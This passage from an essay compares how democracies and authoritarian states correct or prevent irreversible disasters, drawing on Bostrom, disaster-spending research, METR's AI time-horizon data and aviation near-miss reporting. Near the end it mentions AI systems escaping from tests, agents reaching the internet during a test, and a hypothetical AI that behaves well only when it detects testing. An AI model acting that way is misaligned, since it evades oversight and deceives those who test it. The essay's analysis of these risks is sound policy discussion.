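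Transformer also argues that Americans misread China, whose main AI plan focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention superintelligence. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of the think tanks that helped shape President Biden's policy of holding China back. People who wanted stricter AI rules therefore helped spread the idea of an AI race, which their opponents now use against them.

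### The school in Minab

Correction has been weakest in the deadliest of these cases. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November.

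Without those findings, outsiders cannot tell how much AI contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He added that a human makes the final decision, but a person who has to approve hundreds of targets in a day may have little time to check any of them.

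Reporters got officials to talk about what had gone wrong, which would have been much harder under a government that controls the press. But the children's parents have little hope of using American elections or courts. Congress can demand the findings, and its new leaders may do so in January. Until then, nobody outside the government can check whether the Pentagon has fixed the problem.

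## Does correction help when the first mistake cannot be undone?

Britain set up a nuclear inspectorate after Windscale, and the Soviet Union repaired its reactors after Chernobyl. Both countries survived their mistakes and could learn from them. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people have learned to manage most hazards this way, and included Chernobyl and Bhopal among his examples. He was worried about disasters that would wipe out intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its future. With these, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Governments would need to recognise such a danger in advance, act decisively, and accept the sacrifices involved.

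Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, as the first man-made risk of this kind. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but they could not safely test it by setting off a bomb, so they had to rely on calculations. If the calculations had been wrong, no newspaper or election could have corrected the mistake afterwards.

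A first mistake that cannot be undone weakens the case for democracy more than the case for authoritarian rule, because it removes the chance to change course after the harm. But a decisive government still has to know what to prevent. That requires someone to warn that a prestigious project is dangerous before it hurts anybody, which is easier where people can criticise the government freely.

### A vulnerable world

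In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. It was luck that they turned out this way, and nobody knew they would in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

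Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the urn contains no black ball, though he doesn't claim to know that it contains one. If it does, he sees two general defences: policing that can stop any individual or small group from using the technology, and some form of global governance that can stop states from using it. He describes an extreme version of the first, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this system would take less than 1 per cent of the world's output if its yearly cost fell to about $140 a person.

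Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns. Authoritarian states mainly use surveillance for other purposes, so the argument gives little support to authoritarian government, even though China is closer than Sweden to having the system he describes. He also leaves open whether such powers would be desirable overall. He warns that building the system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government would be a single point of failure. To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies before anyone can use the system, which would deliberately add veto players. Watching citizens would also do little about dangers that governments create themselves, such as the anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk.

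Bostrom's critics doubt both the danger and his proposed solution. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would, or over 8,000 people worldwide, but this is a guess. The objection matters less for AI, because a developer could lose control of a system without anyone wanting a disaster. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, before Bostrom's paper was formally published. He was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable, and warned against relying too much on governance.

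In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter for a book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan had already argued that people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". Exaggerated fears of doom could provide the excuse for creating a totalitarian world government. He put the chance at 5 per cent that such a government will arise in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He admits that this figure is guesswork, and he told readers of the blog Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

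Caplan also notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long (Econlib (2005)). The Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Chinese people could return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. This is somewhat reassuring about national dictatorships, but a world government would have no foreign rivals to show its people a better way to live. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people could not escape bad policies by moving abroad.

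A lasting world dictatorship would therefore be an irreversible mistake too. Suppose it would be as bad as permanently losing control of AI. A measure that cuts the risk of losing control by one percentage point is then not worth having if it raises the risk of permanent dictatorship by two. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely, which is a good reason to prefer narrow measures that create little new power. Bostrom himself suggests starting with some of these, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials and better systems for whistleblowers, none of which requires a democracy to watch everyone.

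### Do voters reward prevention?

Elected governments may still neglect prevention if it wins them no votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, the political economists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) tested this with American spending on natural disasters. They combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with data on damage from storms, floods and other disasters, and on federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes.

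Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparedness. The study adjusted for the fact that some counties always vote Republican and some years are bad for the president's party everywhere. Its results therefore depend on whether a county that received unusually high spending in one period also gave the president's party unusually strong support.

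Preparedness was much better value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 in total. The estimate could be too high, because governments often prepare just after a bad disaster, when the next few years would probably have been calmer anyway. Adjusting for earlier damage reduced the measured benefit by only about a fifth. Even if the true total were a third of their estimate, each dollar would still prevent about $5 of damage.

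Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election to 1 cent in the three years before the 2004 election. The 2004 figure rises to 5 cents if it includes grants to fire departments, which were mostly aimed at terrorism.

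Voters may not be as short-sighted as this suggests. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran a national survey experiment and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. The two results can both be right, because a voter may like the idea of flood defences when an interviewer mentions it but never notice the flood those defences prevented. Relief arrives as a cheque, while the benefit of a flood defence may come years after the president who paid for it has left office. If the problem is that people don't notice prevention, politicians could make it more visible by publicising their work.

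The electoral incentive is worse when a disaster is irreversible, because there would be no relief effort for voters to reward. Authoritarian rulers don't need voters' support to prevent disasters, but the earthquake research suggests they don't always have a motive to do so.

### Two governments and a deadline

In an example with invented numbers, two states face a new danger. State A has a free press and several veto players. It learns of the danger in 2 months and needs another 12 to pass a law. In state B, officials hide bad news, so its ruler takes 12 months to learn of the danger but acts 1 month later.

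| Situation | A has acted after | B has acted after |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is hidden | 14 months | 13 months |
| Both governments already know of the danger | 12 months | 1 month |
| The danger is hidden, but A's regulator already has the power to act within a month | 3 months | 13 months |

If a solvent kills ten workers a month in each state, 140 people die in A and 130 in B when the danger is hidden at first. When it is known from the start, 120 die in A and only 10 in B. But if A's regulator already has the power to ban a solvent, a hidden danger kills 30 people in A and still kills 130 in B. So B acts faster when the danger is known from the start, but A can act faster on a hidden one if its regulator already has the power it needs.

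Now suppose the harm becomes irreversible at the end of month 2. If the danger is hidden, neither government acts in time. Even A's well-prepared regulator is a month late, because A learns of the danger only as the deadline passes. B acts in time if it knows of the danger from the start, which is the best case for decisiveness.

If the harm would spread across borders and both states use the technology, everyone's safety depends on the slower state. Giving A's regulator its powers in advance then cuts the delay only from 14 months to 13, because B still doesn't know about the danger. Bostrom makes the same point about a germ that could kill billions, saying it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack proper controls. A therefore benefits if B also learns of the danger quickly.

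The example optimistically assumes that both governments eventually act. Rulers like B's sometimes learn the truth and do nothing, as Mao may have done during the famine, and legislatures like A's sometimes never pass the law.

### The pace of AI

With AI, the technology also changes while a government decides what to do. METR measures the abilities of AI models by their "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

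If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon of 27 hours will grow to about 48 hours in the 3 months that A's prepared regulator needs. It will reach about 330 hours in 13 months and 400 hours, or ten working weeks, in 14 months. A legislature that takes 14 months to respond to a worrying model would therefore be writing rules for models that can do tasks almost 15 times as long as that model could.

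The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would change the date when models reach a given level by only about four months.

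A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI performance on real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmarks, giving governments some useful time. Naam thinks the gap is growing, so they may have longer. But a model may be able to break into a computer system long before it can do a researcher's messy job, and a longer time horizon does not show when a system would become impossible to control.

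Some people inside the companies can see more than the public can. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, less than a year away. If that extrapolation is right, both 13 and 14 months are too long.

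Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable worry if speed is the danger. But legislators and reporters then have to take METR's word for the conclusions, and a free press can't help people notice a danger sooner if it never sees the evidence.

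### Learning from near misses

A government can still learn by trial and error from small failures that come before the big one. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. State secrecy left Chernobyl's operators in much the same position after the Leningrad accident, though it played no part in the airline case.

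In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. The FAA, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed.

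In the invented example, near misses help governments meet the deadline because news of the problem can start to spread before the danger begins. Suppose each government hears about a near miss as quickly as it would hear about real harm. To act before the end of month 2, state A needs a near miss at least 12 months before the danger begins, because its regulator must first get the power to act. State B needs one at least 11 months before, because news reaches it slowly, even though it acts quickly once it hears. If A's regulator already has its powers, A needs only one month.

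B would probably do worse than this, because a near miss kills no one, so it is even easier to hide than a small mining accident. B's ruler could copy the American system and promise not to punish anyone who reports a mistake, but officials know that a ruler without veto players can break that promise after the first embarrassing report. An elected government can break its promises too, but a pilot can challenge a penalty before a judge the government doesn't control.

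Authoritarian governments can also learn from other countries' near misses, as China's standards committee seems to have done when it listed AI systems that had escaped from tests. This is an easy way around their information problem, but it works only for dangers that appear first in a more open country. An American company that hides a near miss may therefore keep both the American and Chinese governments from learning about the danger.

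Incident reporting has limits under any government. People can treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards work, and OpenAI let a test continue after its agents first reached the internet. An AI system that behaved well whenever it detected a test, and misbehaved only once nobody could stop it, might give no warning. Near misses also do little to move politicians. The voters Healy and Malhotra studied rewarded help after a disaster, and a near miss has no victims to help. Bostrom expects the public to support drastic measures after several spectacular disasters, but he thinks the will to act may never appear without such clear evidence. Even clear evidence may not be enough, since decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament.

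### Power to act in advance

Because shocks come too late and near misses attract little attention, a legislature does better to decide beforehand who may stop a dangerous project. It could require approval before a company trains its most advanced models, or let a regulator halt training when certain warning signs appear. The veto players still take part in the decision, but they do so before an emergency begins. As the earlier example about bans showed, much depends on what happens by default when they disagree.

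Bostrom argues similarly that surveillance takes years to build, although a government might need it within hours or days. For AI, the argument supports less frightening surveillance, since a regulator that can halt a few large training runs doesn't need to watch private homes. The regulator must still know where the runs are taking place and have engineers who can tell a serious warning from a false one.

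A democracy can limit such a power without slowing it down. For example, a regulator might be able to stop a project for 30 days on its own, but need the legislature's consent to continue the ban. The veto players would then make it harder to prolong a mistaken ban without delaying the start of a necessary one. Companies could challenge the ban in court afterwards. These limits matter because governments can misuse emergency powers, as critics accused the White House of doing in Anthropic's case. But if the legislature can't agree within 30 days, the limits allow a dangerous project to start again.

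Authoritarian governments can already act without new legislation, but the officials who need that power don't always have it. After the Chernobyl accident, Pripyat's officials had to wait for orders from Moscow. Authority granted in advance is most useful to the people who see the danger first, such as an engineer on a night shift, but a ruler who fears independent officials has reason not to give it to them. That ruler can stop a project within hours, but can also silence the engineer who warned about it.

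Democracies can spread authority more easily than authoritarian states, but they may not fund the agencies that hold it. A regulator that prevents an accident has no visible result to justify its budget, and American spending on preparedness fell even though it was saving money.
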